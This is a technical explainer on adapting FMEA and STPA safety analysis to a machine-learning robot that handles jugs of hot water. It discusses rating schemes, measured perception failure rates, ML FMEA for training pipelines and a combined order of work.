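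Barsalou also compared the two schemes on 10,000 random combinations of ratings. Acting on every product of 100 or more would have required 5,141 actions, while acting only on High priorities would have required 3,199. Of those 3,199, 249 had products below 100, so a cut-off at 100 would have missed them. Real ratings aren't random, so a real FMEA could give quite different totals.

Neither scheme corrects for an inaccurate rating. In one of the medical device rows, image-stabilising software might have overloaded the processor and crashed the system. The team rated this risk 8 × 5 × 1 = 40 and accepted it. The detection rating of 1 assumed that testing would almost certainly catch the problem, but the tests proved ineffective and the company had to correct the product after release. A detection rating of 8 would have given 320. In another row, an AI algorithm could draw the wrong boundary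 in a medical image. This was rated 10 × 3 × 3 = 90, which Barsalou's table would also rank as Low.

### Where the occurrence ratings come from

For a motor or a switch, engineers can often use years of failure records. For perception, the best available figures usually come from benchmarks and stress tests like those in earlier sections. These figures say how often the system fails under the test's conditions, so engineers also need to know how often those conditions arise:

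failures per task = share of tasks with the condition × failure rate under that condition

The stricter search method that Paul and colleagues tested wrongly reported 7.5% of absent objects as present. If an owner asks for an absent object in 4% of tasks, that gives 3 false reports per 1,000 tasks. In a home where people often lend things out and the share is 20%, it gives 15. (Both shares are invented.)

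The failure rate may not carry over to another home. Molloy and McDermid warn that learned models often generalise poorly beyond their training data and tend to be overconfident about rare inputs. The rate also depends on the object. In Shrote and colleagues' test, the Spot robot always found an orange cone but usually missed a blue chair, and clear glass may be closer to the chair in difficulty.

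Error rates can also change within one building. In a scenario from Negri's analysis of the warehouse robot, the lighting gradually shifts to a cooler colour and accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. The error rate more than quadruples, but the occurrence rating in the table does not change.

It therefore seems better to record the measured rate and its test conditions next to the rating, and to mark guesses as guesses. The SAE International standard *SAE1025 Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (January 2026) includes a quantitative form of FMEA that uses calculated or estimated failure rates.

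### FMEA for the training process

The rows so far describe a finished robot. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the process that produces a machine learning model. It divides the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model, and gives a table of failure modes, causes and common remedies for each.

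Several entries in the table apply to the jug robot. One is an unrepresentative test set, which gives a false sense of reliability, as would happen if engineers tested the robot only on matt, opaque objects. Another is poor handling of missing values, such as the holes that glass leaves in a depth image. The table's remedy is to standardise how the team cleans its data. This is sensible but general, and an engineer would still need an experiment like Rasool and colleagues' to decide whether to fill the holes. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledged that they had yet to demonstrate the method on a real application.

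*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) extends the method and illustrates it with autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. A new "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses hazards for the whole system. This fills an important gap, because a table about training data doesn't show whether a mislabelled jug would hurt anyone. Another new step covers how teams construct correct answers or reward signals. It should help a team notice when a reward ignores spilled hot water, as SayCan's does. The paper also rewrites the criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because teams had found the traditional ones ambiguous for machine learning.

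### Would FMEA have missed Amazon's two cases?

Negri's slides describe two of the warehouse robot's nine unsafe control actions, the late world-state update and the confident but wrong one, as "hardly capturable with traditional FMEA". The slides include no FMEA for comparison, but a reader can test the claim by trying to write FMEA rows for these two actions.

The failure modes are easy to find with the perception prompts. "Report the robot's position to within 0.2 metres" can fail by being late or wrong in value, and "recognise people" can fail by being wrong in value. The causes are harder:

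| Cause in Negri's analysis | Would a list of parts and their faults include it? |
|---|---|
| The motion sensor drifts | Yes |
| The lidar signal weakens | Yes |
| Someone moves a stack of pallets | Probably not |
| Workers wear yellow vests | Probably not |
| The lighting changes colour | Probably not |

In the last three rows, every part works as its makers intended. The claim is therefore fair for an FMEA that lists how each piece of hardware could break, but too strong for one that starts from functions and also covers the surroundings. This test benefits from hindsight, since a team starting with a blank table might not think of yellow vests.

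Other cases in the same analysis would illustrate the point better. In one, the scene contains 15 people and 8 robots, and the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds even though each component stays within its own limit. An FMEA that examined the components separately would find nothing wrong.

### What each method tends to find

FMEA works forward from a failure to its effects, while STPA works back from a loss to the commands that could cause it. FMEA is strong on known faults in individual parts because the team must go through them all. Suppose the force sensor in the robot's wrist sticks at 0.8 kilograms, the weight of the empty jug, so that every full jug passes the weight check. An FMEA that includes the sensor should catch this. STPA also considers faulty feedback, but it doesn't require a list of every way each part can break.

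FMEA's main weakness is combinations of failures, as Barsalou notes. The camera's row gets a good detection rating because the force sensor would reveal a full jug. The sensor's row may get a good rating because the camera would usually show the water. If the sensor sticks and the water is hard to see, both safeguards fail together, and neither row covers that case. FMEA can also hide a shared cause. Clear glass can make the jug disappear from the depth map, make it look like a vase and make its contents invisible, but FMEA would list these in three rows with separate ratings. Molloy and McDermid expect many such shared failures in perception systems, but leave them to later work.

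STPA is better suited to these interactions because analysts examine the whole control loop. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes several methods the self-driving car company uses and says STPA may be better at finding dangerous interactions between components. But analysts can't use STPA to estimate how often the sensor sticks.

The measured differences between FMEA and STPA are smaller than this contrast suggests. Sulaman (2017) applied both to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and found that they gave similar results. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, students were 12% more effective with STPA than with FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer on average. Neither study involved a robot that follows spoken instructions in a cluttered home, where interactions probably matter more.

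### An order of work that uses both

Starting with STPA makes sense because it needs only a sketch of the control loop. Perreault and Gallegos point out that companies often require an FMEA before the design details it depends on exist. Stefanakos and colleagues worked in the opposite order on their mammography robot, using prompt words to find technical and procedural deviations and then STPA for interactions with users. Either order can work if the results of each analysis feed into the other. For the jug robot, the steps could be:

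1. Use STPA to define the losses and hazards, draw the control loop and list the unsafe control actions, such as tilting a jug of hot water.
2. For each of these commands, list the facts that the planner relies on, such as the jug's identity, place and contents.
3. Ask the five perception questions about each fact and write an FMEA row for every plausible failure. The safety checks need rows too, including the force sensor.
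4. Take the severity from the STPA losses and the occurrence from tests in similar scenes. Rank the rows by action priority, or by measured rates where they exist.
5. Sort the rows by cause. If clear glass appears in three of them, or two rows rely on each other's safeguard, return to STPA and write a scenario in which everything fails at once.
6. Apply ML FMEA to the training of any learned component that appears in a high-priority row.
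7. After installation, compare the robot's logs with the occurrence ratings. Repeat steps 3 to 5 when the detector changes or the robot moves to another home.
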